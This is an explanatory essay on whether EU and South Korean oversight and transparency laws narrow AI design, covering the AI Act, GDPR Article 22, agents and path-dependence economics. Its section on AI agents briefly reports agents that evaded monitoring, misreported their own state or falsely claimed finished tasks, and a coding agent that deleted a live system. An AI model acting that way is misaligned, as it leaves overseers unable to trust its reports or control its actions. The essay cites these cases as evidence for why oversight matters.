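# Whether laws requiring human oversight and transparency narrow how AI can be built

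## What the laws require, and what it would mean to narrow AI design

Several jurisdictions now require that people be able to supervise an artificial intelligence (AI) system, understand its output and, in some cases, get reasons for a decision it influenced. The European Union included such duties in its data protection law in 2016 and its AI Act in 2024, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Because these rules affect how a system works, they have started a dispute about the design space of AI, the range of ways to build a system. The dispute is mainly about how autonomous a system is and how readable its workings are. Critics say the rules favour AI that advises a human or runs on a simple model, and that better designs may never reach the market as a result. Regulators reply that the rules set aims and leave the design to the builder. Some researchers want lawmakers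 to restrict certain designs on purpose.

A hospital buying software to rank emergency patients might choose between two products. The advising tool reads a patient's record and vital signs and suggests a priority, which a doctor accepts or changes. The deciding tool sets the priority itself and calls patients in that order. Even if the deciding tool did slightly better in trials, the hospital would have to find out whether the law allows its use, what extra staff and paperwork it would require, and what the hospital could tell a patient who had waited too long. The manufacturer would have faced the same questions years earlier, when it chose which kind of tool to develop. If the answers regularly lead manufacturers to choose the advising tool, the law is narrowing AI design.

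*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) sorts medical software into three levels of automation. An assisting system labels a photograph of a skin lesion benign or malignant and leaves the diagnosis to the clinician, who can look at the same photograph. A partly automated system sorts the images and shows a clinician only the borderline ones. A fully automated system acts without human involvement. An example would be an insulin pump that learns the wearer's habits from sensors, a fitness tracker and a phone's location, and delivers doses accordingly.

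### Autonomy, readability and three separate duties

With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect, as the doctor does with the advising tool. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene or stop it. A hospital could run the deciding tool this way if a nurse monitored the queue. The EU's non-binding 2019 ethics guidelines already recommended oversight through approaches such as human in the loop. However, Pavlidis adds in *Unlocking the Black Box* (2024) that no single arrangement suits every system.

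An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. One example is a scorecard that adds two points for a fast pulse and three for low blood pressure. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Pavlidis attributes the opacity of neural networks to their many layers, their non-linear steps and the internal features they learn, which need not match any human concept.

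The usual remedy for an opaque model is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result. Van Kolfschooten doubts that such maps reliably give people what they need to understand a result. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) adds, from its review of research, that explanations can be inaccurate, can change when the input changes slightly, and can give a false impression that a system is free of bias. Whether the law accepts such explanations therefore matters to anyone who builds opaque models.

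How autonomously a system acts is independent of how easily people can understand it. A simple points card can manage a patient queue without a doctor's involvement, while a neural network can be limited to giving advice. A law may constrain one property without affecting the other, which is a reason to distinguish three duties that people in this debate tend to conflate.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives it | Main EU provisions |
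|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Developer and user of the system | The person who supervises the system | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
| Transparency towards the user | Developer | The organisation that uses the system | AI Act, Article 13 |
| Reasons for the person affected | The organisation that uses the system | The patient, applicant or employee | AI Act, Article 86; data protection law, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 |

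A hospital may meet one duty and fail another. Its doctors could understand the triage software thoroughly while its patients learn nothing.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act sets duties according to risk, and its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems*, the draft guidelines treat a medical device such as the skin-lesion tool as high-risk if it has to pass a third-party assessment.

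Both triage tools fall into the high-risk class, unless the manufacturer can use an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. The class depends on the tool's use, so having a doctor make the final decision is not enough by itself to take the advising tool out of it. Under the Act, the manufacturer is the provider, the party that develops a system, and the hospital is the deployer, the party that uses it.

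Article 14 sets out the oversight duty in five paragraphs, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Paragraph 1 requires providers to build high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider may build these measures into the system where technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

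Paragraph 4 turns to the person doing the overseeing. The provider must supply the system in such a way that this person can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
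- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

None of these five abilities requires a doctor to approve every ranking in advance. A stop button and a power to reverse outputs fit a human on the loop quite well, and paragraph 3 would make little sense if every high-risk system had to have the same low level of autonomy. The warning about automation bias applies particularly to systems that give recommendations, so the drafters did not assume that a system is safe because it only gives advice.

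The power to reverse an output is hard to apply to autonomous designs because its usefulness depends on the task. A nurse can move a patient back up the queue, but nobody can undo a dose of insulin or a surgical cut. A manufacturer of a device that gives insulin or performs surgery, if it wants to be certain of complying, has some reason to require human approval before the device acts, even though the article does not specify that arrangement.

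Paragraph 5 is much stricter but covers only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may take no action on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is a full human-in-the-loop rule, so in the uses the paragraph covers, a system cannot lawfully act on a match by itself, say by locking a door. EU or national law may lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is considered disproportionate.

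As a deployer, the hospital has its own duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though they remain free to organise their own staff and resources to do this. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months in most cases. Deployers of Annex III systems must tell people that they are subject to such a system, whether it makes decisions or only assists with them, so the drafters evidently expected some high-risk systems to make decisions.

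### Information for the hospital, reasons for the patient

Under Article 13, providers must make the operation of a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" but does not prescribe a kind of model. Most of the article concerns the instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks, the human oversight measures and the upkeep the system needs.

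Other items are qualified: instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". A manufacturer of an opaque triage model could supply much of this material, such as error rates by age group, even if no one could trace how the network produced a single ranking. Pavlidis distinguishes transparency, which discloses how a system works, from explainability, which goes further by showing what lay behind a decision and is harder to achieve. In 2024 Pavlidis considered the exact techniques and requirements for explainability under the Act still unsettled.

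Article 86 is the only one of these AI Act provisions that gives the patient a right to reasons. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer makes a decision based on output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person may then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, and EU or national law can restrict the right.

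The hospital must explain its own decision, and the explanation it can give depends on which triage tool it uses. With the advising tool, the hospital can report that the software suggested a low priority and that the doctor agreed because the patient's breathing was normal. With the deciding tool, there is no doctor's reasoning to report, so the main elements of the decision are whatever drove the software's output. If the model is also opaque, the hospital can offer little more than a post hoc explanation. Article 86 therefore most affects designs that are both autonomous and opaque. The duty falls on the deployer, so it reaches the manufacturer only through what hospitals are willing to buy.

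Van Kolfschooten points out that the right to an explanation does not cover decisions made with AI medical devices, which are classed as high-risk through Annex I. A patient given a wrong skin-cancer diagnosis could therefore not invoke it, although a patient whom a triage system ranked too low might be able to. According to an analysis from AlgoSoc, the right will probably have limited practical impact because it overlaps with a right in data protection law. Where it does apply, it can matter a good deal, because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, according to the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual*.

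Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone these high-risk duties, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* page now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as triage tools, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in another chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear how far a patient could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

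The duties for medical devices may also turn out lighter than the articles suggest. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), allows the Commission to limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, where product law gives equivalent protection.

### Data protection law and a comparison from South Korea

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) already applies. Its Article 22 covers decisions made autonomously, giving people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, the decision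 is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. An organisation relying on consent or contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

The rules are stricter for health data. Under Article 22(4), as van Kolfschooten explains it, an organisation may base a fully automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of public interest, and with suitable safeguards. The deciding tool would need consent or a public interest ground for every patient, and an unconscious patient cannot consent. The advising tool avoids these requirements, provided that the doctor has a real role in the decision. European data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone competent to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the word "decision" broadly in a case about credit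 scores.

No other part of these laws treats the two tools so differently. The AI Act puts both in one class and scales the oversight to the risk, whereas a hospital can avoid Article 22 entirely by adding a doctor. Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* reports criticism that fully automated decisions may be rare, and that staff may rubber-stamp the software's output if nominal involvement is enough. It treats the AI Act's demand for effective oversight as an improvement on Article 22.

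GDPR Articles 13 to 15 add rights to information. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains personal data, from the person or another source, and Article 15 applies when the person asks for access. In the same words, all three require the organisation to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. This duty applies "at least" to the decisions that Article 22 covers, so it again applies less fully to tools that only advise.

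European data protection authorities expect a person affected by a decision to receive general information about the considerations behind it and their weight. The information should be useful enough for the person to contest the result. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, also mentions an explanation of the decision itself. Scholars have long disputed whether that amounts to a right to an explanation.

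South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes such duties outside Europe. AuntMinnieEurope's *One tool, many rulebooks* lists its main requirements as notice to users, impact assessments and documented human oversight. Fines are modest, although some violations can lead to prison. The same article found that the law's practical effect on hospital radiology was largely unreported outside Korean-language coverage, so the law cannot yet be used as evidence for or against the claim that these duties narrow AI design.

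### Kinds of rule and kinds of narrowing

Lawyers distinguish two ways of regulating a product. A design standard prescribes how to build it, such as requiring a fire door to be made of steel of a given thickness. A performance standard prescribes a result and leaves the means open, such as requiring the door to hold back a fire for thirty minutes. The regulators' case rests on the claim that the AI Act is a performance standard.

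Most of Article 14 reads like a performance standard, with effective oversight as the required result. But whether oversight is effective is a matter of judgement, unlike the thirty minutes in the fire test, which can be measured. The technical standards meant to give manufacturers something to test against were behind schedule in July 2026, which was one reason legislators gave for the postponement. Paragraph 5 is closer to a design standard because it prescribes a specific arrangement, the double check. A performance standard can also become a design standard in practice, as when only steel doors pass the fire test and manufacturers therefore have to use steel.

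Some rules prescribe a procedure instead. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* describes SR 11-7, American guidance which recommends that independent teams with real influence challenge a bank's models at every stage. The guidance recommends doing this in proportion to the bank's size and complexity, and does not set precise requirements for every bank.

A rule of any form can narrow the design space in three ways, which a city's traffic policy can illustrate. The first is exclusion. If the city admits only cars with no exhaust emissions, a petrol car cannot comply however much its owner spends. The second is a cost penalty. If the city instead caps emissions at a level that a petrol car can meet with an expensive filter, the car stays on the road at a disadvantage. The third is lock-in, the persistence of a design's lead after the cause of that lead has gone.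 If the city repeals its rule after fifteen years, when the filling stations have closed and mechanics no longer know how to repair petrol engines, people keep buying electric cars.

In the hospital, a rule that a doctor must confirm every ranking would exclude the deciding tool. A rule that let the tool run with a trained supervisor watching would impose a cost penalty, perhaps a small one if a single nurse could watch several queues. Lock-in would mean hospitals kept buying advising tools after lawmakers had relaxed the rule, because their staff, contracts and records were already organized around those tools.

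Each of these effects needs its own evidence. If an autonomous tool costs more to run lawfully, that establishes a cost penalty, but a large enough gain in performance could still outweigh it. Establishing lock-in requires looking at what manufacturers build after a rule is removed, because a design the rule excluded may return. A cost penalty could also lead to lock-in without excluding any design, if it lasted long enough for one design to receive all the investment. The absence of tools that make decisions does not by itself prove any of the three effects, because fear of lawsuits, doctors' preferences or technical weakness could keep such tools off the market even without an oversight law.

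## The case that oversight and transparency rules narrow AI design

Critics argue that oversight and transparency rules can narrow AI design through incentives, even if no law bans a design by name. Their argument has four premises. First, the AI systems that perform best are often opaque or autonomous. Second, the rules burden those systems more than simpler or advisory rivals. Third, developers and investors therefore favour the rivals. Fourth, the rivals improve with use, so their lead grows and may outlast the rules. If all four premises hold, a hospital could still be using a weaker triage tool long after lawmakers repeal the rules.

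### Early warnings about the GDPR

The argument began with data protection law. Two years before the GDPR applied, Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, warned that the regulation might force "a complete overhaul" of widely used techniques. They reasoned that any adequate explanation must at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. A person refused a loan might ask which facts counted most, or whether the model treats minority applicants worse. Both questions are easy to answer for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, but such a model can represent only simple relationships. Deep neural networks can represent far more, but Goodman and Flaxman saw little hope of explaining the weights inside them. The GDPR's fines, up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, made the problem hard for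 companies to ignore.

Although critics later cited their paper, Goodman and Flaxman welcomed the pressure on design and called these "good problems to have". They expected computer scientists to respond with fairer and more transparent algorithms, and pointed to early research on measuring how much each input influences a model without examining its internal workings.

In January 2018, Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, tweeted that the GDPR would require algorithms to explain their output and so make deep learning illegal. Synced's *Will New EU Regulations Starve Data-Hungry Deep Learning Models?* (2018) reported a milder warning that the law might outlaw some algorithms.

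The tweet "started a firestorm", according to KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?*, which collected lawyers' views on it. Sandra Wachter of Oxford thought the GDPR gave people general information about how a system works but no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the right to "meaningful information" is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. Even on their reading, developers of neural networks could use counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and two colleagues proposed. These tell a refused borrower, for example, that the bank would have lent to someone earning £45,000 instead of £30,000. Producing one doesn't require anyone to understand the network's internal workings.

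The prediction that the GDPR would rule out deep learning was wrong, though the law could still have made it more expensive. Deep learning remained legal after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and eight years later the EU was setting up supervision of the most capable neural networks. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that from 2 August 2026 the EU could demand access to frontier models, with an evaluation unit of 36 staff.

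### Why the better system might be opaque or autonomous

The premise about opacity depends on simple models leaving out how factors interact. A points card for triage adds the same two points for a fast pulse in every patient. A neural network can learn that a fast pulse matters more when blood pressure is falling and less when a child has a fever. Someone could add those exceptions to the card, but with a few hundred of them, nobody could follow it either. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, argues that many important policy problems involve a large number of interacting influences, and that the most useful models for these problems are often the hardest to understand.

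The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank that promotes data-driven innovation, told the US government that nobody can maximise explainability without losing accuracy. It relied on work by Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess, who compare a fully transparent ten-variable formula with a complex algorithm that predicts better but is harder to check. They proposed targeted audits to identify what drives particular kinds of error, rather than to explain the average prediction. This supports the critics' objection to blanket explanation duties, but it also gives regulators a reason to ask some questions about opaque models. Measurements of the accuracy gap in practice vary a good deal.

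Critics who favour autonomous AI argue that a human decision-maker can make the result worse. Coyle cites a model of American bail decisions in which replacing judges with an algorithm would cut the prison population by 40% with no rise in reoffending. But Coyle also warns that an algorithm needs a precise objective, which public policy often lacks. When British schools cancelled exams during the pandemic, an algorithm gave most weight to each school's past results and marked down many strong pupils at weak schools. The people who commissioned it wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not decided how much unfairness to individuals they would accept to do so. The case for autonomy is therefore stronger where everyone wants the same thing, as in Coyle's example of a diagnosis, which both doctor and patient want to be accurate.

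Medicine also provides a strong argument against requiring explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors routinely use treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although why it helps is not settled. Trials justify these treatments. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also misled doctors into using some that were ineffective. London concluded that medicine should likewise test whether an AI system is accurate and reliable at a specific task, and limit its use to that task.

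Wallace and Castro (2018) make a similar argument in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation. If an opaque system classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can check the result with a biopsy without knowing how the system reached it. On this view, the need for an explanation depends on how serious the decision is and whether anyone can test the result independently.

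That condition limits the argument. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed. These cases have no equivalent of the biopsy, and the person affected may have little to go on besides the reasons. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a pill's chemistry stays the same from one hospital to the next, while a model tested on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's. An explanation might help staff notice the difference, but so could repeated testing. London's argument is therefore a stronger objection to Article 86, which requires reasons for an individual decision, than to Article 13, which mainly requires the kind of performance data that London wants.

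### How the rules could steer investment

Wallace and Castro also argued that human review raises the cost of using complex models. The GDPR lets people obtain human review of certain automated decisions, and European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, which takes longer when the model is more complex. A loan officer might check a ten-item scorecard in minutes but need a specialist's help with a model that has thousands of inputs. Wallace and Castro described the right to review as "essentially a tax on AI systems" whose calculations would be impractical for a person.

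Wallace and Castro expected companies that had to explain their AI's decisions to use less data and simpler models, or to give up on AI altogether. Some companies might go back to human decision-makers, whose decisions do not trigger the same duty to explain. Wallace and Castro thought that would be a mistake, since people are often less accurate than algorithms, more prone to bias, and poor at reporting their own reasons. They also expected legal uncertainty to add to the effect, because many companies would follow the strictest reading of the law to avoid fines. They proposed that any duty to explain or oversee a decision should depend on how serious it is, and should apply equally whether a person or a machine makes it.

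These were predictions, since the GDPR did not apply until two months later. The tax may also be smaller than it sounds, because a company that relies on consent or a contract must provide a reviewer only when someone asks for one. Its review costs therefore depend on how many people contest their decisions. If one applicant in a hundred does, a complex model that makes fewer bad loans could still save more than the reviews cost. The tax argument applies best to a rule that requires a person to approve every decision, which would be much more expensive.

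*Design Mandate Proposals Threaten American AI Leadership* (Lyons, 2025) argues that standardised model design requires "a level of homogeneity in products" and so leaves companies fewer ways to compete. Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also argues that compliance costs protect established firms from start-ups and that fear of lawsuits keeps customers away from AI. Lyons would apply existing discrimination law to the outcomes of decisions rather than regulate design. Lyons's precedent is the Betamax case of 1984, in which the US Supreme Court declined to let film studios block Sony's video recorder just because people could use it to infringe copyright.

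Lyons was attacking a requirement in Colorado's AI law that developers document their efforts against bias, not a duty of oversight or explanation. The article also does not explain how documentation would affect design. Two companies could file similar bias assessments for very different models, so a documentation duty does not by itself standardise design.

If rules did make AI systems more alike, the systems could make more errors overall. The Center for Data Innovation cites research on employers that screen candidates with the same algorithm. When the shared tool wrongly rejects a good candidate, all of those employers miss the candidate, whereas with different tools one of them might not. Total errors can therefore rise even if the shared tool is the most accurate one available. But more than 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, already relied on a single vendor's tools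 to screen résumés, which suggests that ordinary purchasing can also lead to uniformity.

### AI agents and the oversight duty

By 2026, AI agents, which pursue complex goals with limited human oversight, had become the main test of the critics' argument. An agent running a hospital's patient queue might order tests, message staff and rebook appointments, taking dozens of actions a minute. If a nurse had to approve each one, the hospital would lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

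*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes a concern that the oversight requirement "may be fundamentally incompatible" with agents, which developers build to act independently. It adds that the European Commission may consider a system's autonomy when it assesses risk. More autonomous systems are therefore more likely to count as high-risk and to need more oversight, which penalizes developers for the autonomy that makes agents useful.

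*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the abilities Article 14(4) requires for the overseer assume that a person can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse what it does. Both are hard to guarantee. A stop button, for example, cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Article 14 in effect requires an agent's operator to decide how much oversight each action needs, and no existing infrastructure can enforce such decisions while the agent runs. If that is right, some agents in high-risk uses cannot currently comply, and the law excludes them at least until someone builds the missing tools.

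The same paper contains evidence for the other side. It describes agents that learned to evade monitoring and misreport their own state, and others that falsely reported finishing tasks. These failures are why people want oversight. In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) agree that the Act's drafters did not have agents in mind, but they conclude that the EU should close the gaps. They mention a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business after its coding agent Kiro deleted a live system.

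*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that there are structural limits to overseeing an agent by reacting to its actions as they happen. It proposes that people instead exercise much of their oversight in advance, through how they design the agent. It compares this approach with the abilities listed in Article 14(4) and finds the two compatible, but leaves open who should be responsible for the advance planning. If regulators accepted that reading, the rules would make autonomous agents more expensive but would not exclude them.

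Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, renews Wallace and Castro's complaint about double standards. Nearly every framework treats the agent as the source of risk and the human as a reliable safeguard, and Hardoon wants both to meet the same standards. No one has measured how far the present rules restrict agents. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that governance research lists the constraints on agents but does not work out which combinations of autonomy and capability remain viable under them.

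### How an early lead could last

The critics' larger claim is that the rules can cause lock-in, which would do more harm than a cost penalty that ended with the rule. The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and a better-known article of 1989. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because suppliers learn from experience and improve it.

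The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives figures adapted from the 1989 article in *Path Dependence*. A buyer who prefers B values it at 10 at the start and A at 8, while a buyer who prefers A has the opposite values. Every ten adoptions add 1 to a technology's value, or 0.1 each. A buyer who prefers B will therefore switch to A when

A's lead in adoptions > (10 − 8) / 0.1 = 20.

Since the two types of buyer arrive in random order, the lead at first goes up and down like the score in a series of coin tosses. Nobody can predict at the start which technology will win, but eventually one gets more than 20 ahead. From then on, buyers of both types choose it. Its lead grows with each purchase, so a small subsidy for the loser no longer helps.

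The winner can also be the worse technology. In Arthur's second example, all buyers have the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while technology B is worth 4 and gains 3. Each buyer in turn picks A because it is worth more at the time. If they had all picked B, it would have been worth as much after 30 adoptions as A was after 30. After 90, B would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A after the same number.

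A repealed law most resembles the case that Arthur considered the most common in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. When conditions change, better alternatives cannot get started because users and supporting equipment have already adapted to the existing technology. Arthur's examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways.

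Nuclear power shows how a government can supply the initial lead. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, dominated instead. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, starts from the view that light water is inferior to other technologies and attributes its success largely to early adoption and heavy development. The US Navy had chosen light water for submarines, so the design had a long head start when utilities began ordering power stations.

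This history helps the critics' case because the Navy's reasons had little to do with generating cheap electricity on land. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because reactors run for decades, while a hospital can replace a model within a few years. Staff training, contracts and record systems last longer than models, so any lock-in in AI would more likely come from them. It is also impossible to measure how good the rival reactors would have become with the same investment, and a claim that regulation held back a superior AI design would have the same problem.

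The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in happens often. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three situations. An early choice may last without doing any harm. It may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Or people may stay with a worse option even though a better one is known and feasible. Only the last is a market failure, and they consider it very hard to establish. The owner of a better technology can sell it below cost to early buyers and recover the money later. They also dispute the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies in which the rival Dvorak layout had an advantage of 2% to 6% at most.

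Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new, so buyers and suppliers may commit to one option before anyone knows which is better. The objection also applies less clearly to legal rules. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for inefficient lock-in "in private markets" and added that less is known about other settings. An owner can offer discounts to compete with a rival, but not to sell a product that customers may not lawfully use.

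### A worked example with two AI designs

Suppose design A, a tool that advises, is worth 100 to the first firm that adopts it, and complying with an oversight rule costs 5. Design B, a tool that decides, is worth 110, but compliance costs 20. Each adoption of a design adds 2 to its value for the next firm. Under the rule, the first firm gets 95 from A and 90 from B, so it chooses A. Without the rule, it would have chosen B. The second firm gets 97 from A and still 90 from B, and each later firm has a stronger reason to choose A than the one before.

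| Firms that have adopted A | A under the rule | B under the rule | A after repeal | B after repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| 4 | 103 | 90 | 108 | 110 |
| 5 | 105 | 90 | 110 | 110 |
| 6 | 107 | 90 | 112 | 110 |

If lawmakers repeal the rule after four adoptions, the next firm chooses B, by 110 to 108, and the rule has no lasting effect. If they repeal it after six, the next firm chooses A, by 112 to 110, and so do all later firms. A and B tie after five adoptions, when A's accumulated gains of 10 equal B's original advantage.

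After six firms have adopted A, it makes sense for later firms to stay with it. If all later firms switched to B together, they would get 110, 112, 114 and so on, while firms that stayed with A would get 112, 114, 116. But if the first six firms had adopted B, the seventh would now get 122 instead of 112. Liebowitz and Margolis could fairly say that the market has nothing left to correct, and the critics could answer that the law caused the loss.

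The result depends on nobody promoting B. Suppose one company owns B and can see what will happen. While the rule is still in force, the company pays the first firm a little over 5 to choose B. The second firm then needs a little over 3 and the third a little over 1. The fourth chooses B without a payment, because B is now worth 96 to it and the alternative 95. The owner has overcome the rule's cost penalty for a little more than 9 in total, and it can recover the money by charging later customers more. This works only if the rule permits B and the owner knows B's true value, can afford the early losses and can stop competitors from copying B.

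The result depends just as much on the assumption that what firms learn from A is useless for B. If half of each gain carried over, for instance because both tools use the same patient records, the turning point would come after ten adoptions instead of five. The result also depends on the gains continuing. If each design stopped improving after four adoptions, A would never exceed 108, and B would win no matter when the repeal came.

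Lock-in also requires that B have no customers elsewhere. If one firm abroad adopted B for every firm at home that adopted A, and the experience carried over, B would be worth 122 after six rounds and A would be worth 112. Firms at home would still choose A under the rule, by 107 to 102, but they would switch to B as soon as the rule ended. A rule in one market is therefore much less likely to cause lock-in than the same rule everywhere.

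The example also holds the cost of compliance fixed, but better tools for supervising or explaining B could reduce it. Before the first adoption, a cost below 15 would be enough for B to win under the rule. After four adoptions of A, the cost would have to fall below 7.

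## The regulators' answer: the law sets aims and leaves the design open

In the worked example, the deciding tool costs 20 to run lawfully and the advising tool only 5. Regulators deny that the law sets any such gap. They say the AI Act states what oversight and transparency must achieve and leaves the design open. On this view, a developer who finds a cheap way to supervise an autonomous system, or to explain an opaque one, keeps all the savings.

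### What the AI Act leaves to the builder

The defence begins with the Act's definition of AI, which covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", as quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act therefore regulates systems that make decisions but does not ban them as a class. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. These bans apply to how AI is used, whether the system is a neural network or a points card.

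No article names a modelling method that high-risk systems must use. Article 14 asks for oversight "commensurate" with risk, autonomy and context, and the AI Act's *Recital 73* leaves the provider to identify suitable measures before the system goes on sale. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace this flexibility to a Commission White Paper of 2020, which listed several forms of oversight:

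- a person validates the output before it takes effect;
- the output takes effect at once and a person reviews it afterwards;
- a person monitors the system and can correct it or switch it off in real time;
- the builder sets operating limits in advance, and the system hands over to a person when it reaches them.

Only the first puts a human in the loop. Under the last, an insulin pump could choose doses by itself within a range a doctor sets and sound an alarm at its limits.

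Officials also point out that few systems face these duties. The Commission describes the high-risk category as "limited and proportionate", and its 2021 impact assessment assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would fall into it. The assessment put compliance costs at roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its price, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. That sum pays for a small part of one employee's time, so the Commission evidently expected occasional supervision rather than a person approving every output of a busy system.

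The small share of uses classed as high-risk offers limited reassurance, because those uses include hiring, credit and medical devices, where critics expect opaque or autonomous systems to bring the largest gains. A rule that doesn't affect 90% of AI applications could still determine which designs hospitals and banks can buy.

Within the high-risk class, the Act favors advisory tools less than critics suppose. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* confirms that adding a doctor does not remove a system from the class.

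Technical standards are voluntary too. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a system is legally presumed to comply if its provider follows a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that ignores the standard may prove compliance in another way, but the presumption is still worth money. The standard on oversight is unfinished. If it describes familiar arrangements, the maker of a familiar product can follow it, while the maker of an unusual one has to persuade the authorities without the presumption. For biometric systems, Article 43 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the official text of the AI Act, requires a provider that has not applied the standards to pay for an outside assessment that a provider following them can avoid.

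According to *Recital 25*, the AI Act does not cover product development before a system reaches the market, or systems built solely for scientific research. A laboratory can therefore build any triage system and run it on old patient records. The exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, which an autonomous tool would need to show that it outperforms a doctor. It also does little for investors, who pay for development because they expect to sell the result.

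One transitional rule favours old designs. Article 111 applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that keeps selling its old scoring tool unchanged can therefore avoid costs that a competitor with a new model must pay. These costs apply to any new system or significant redesign, including one that replaces an opaque model with an interpretable one.

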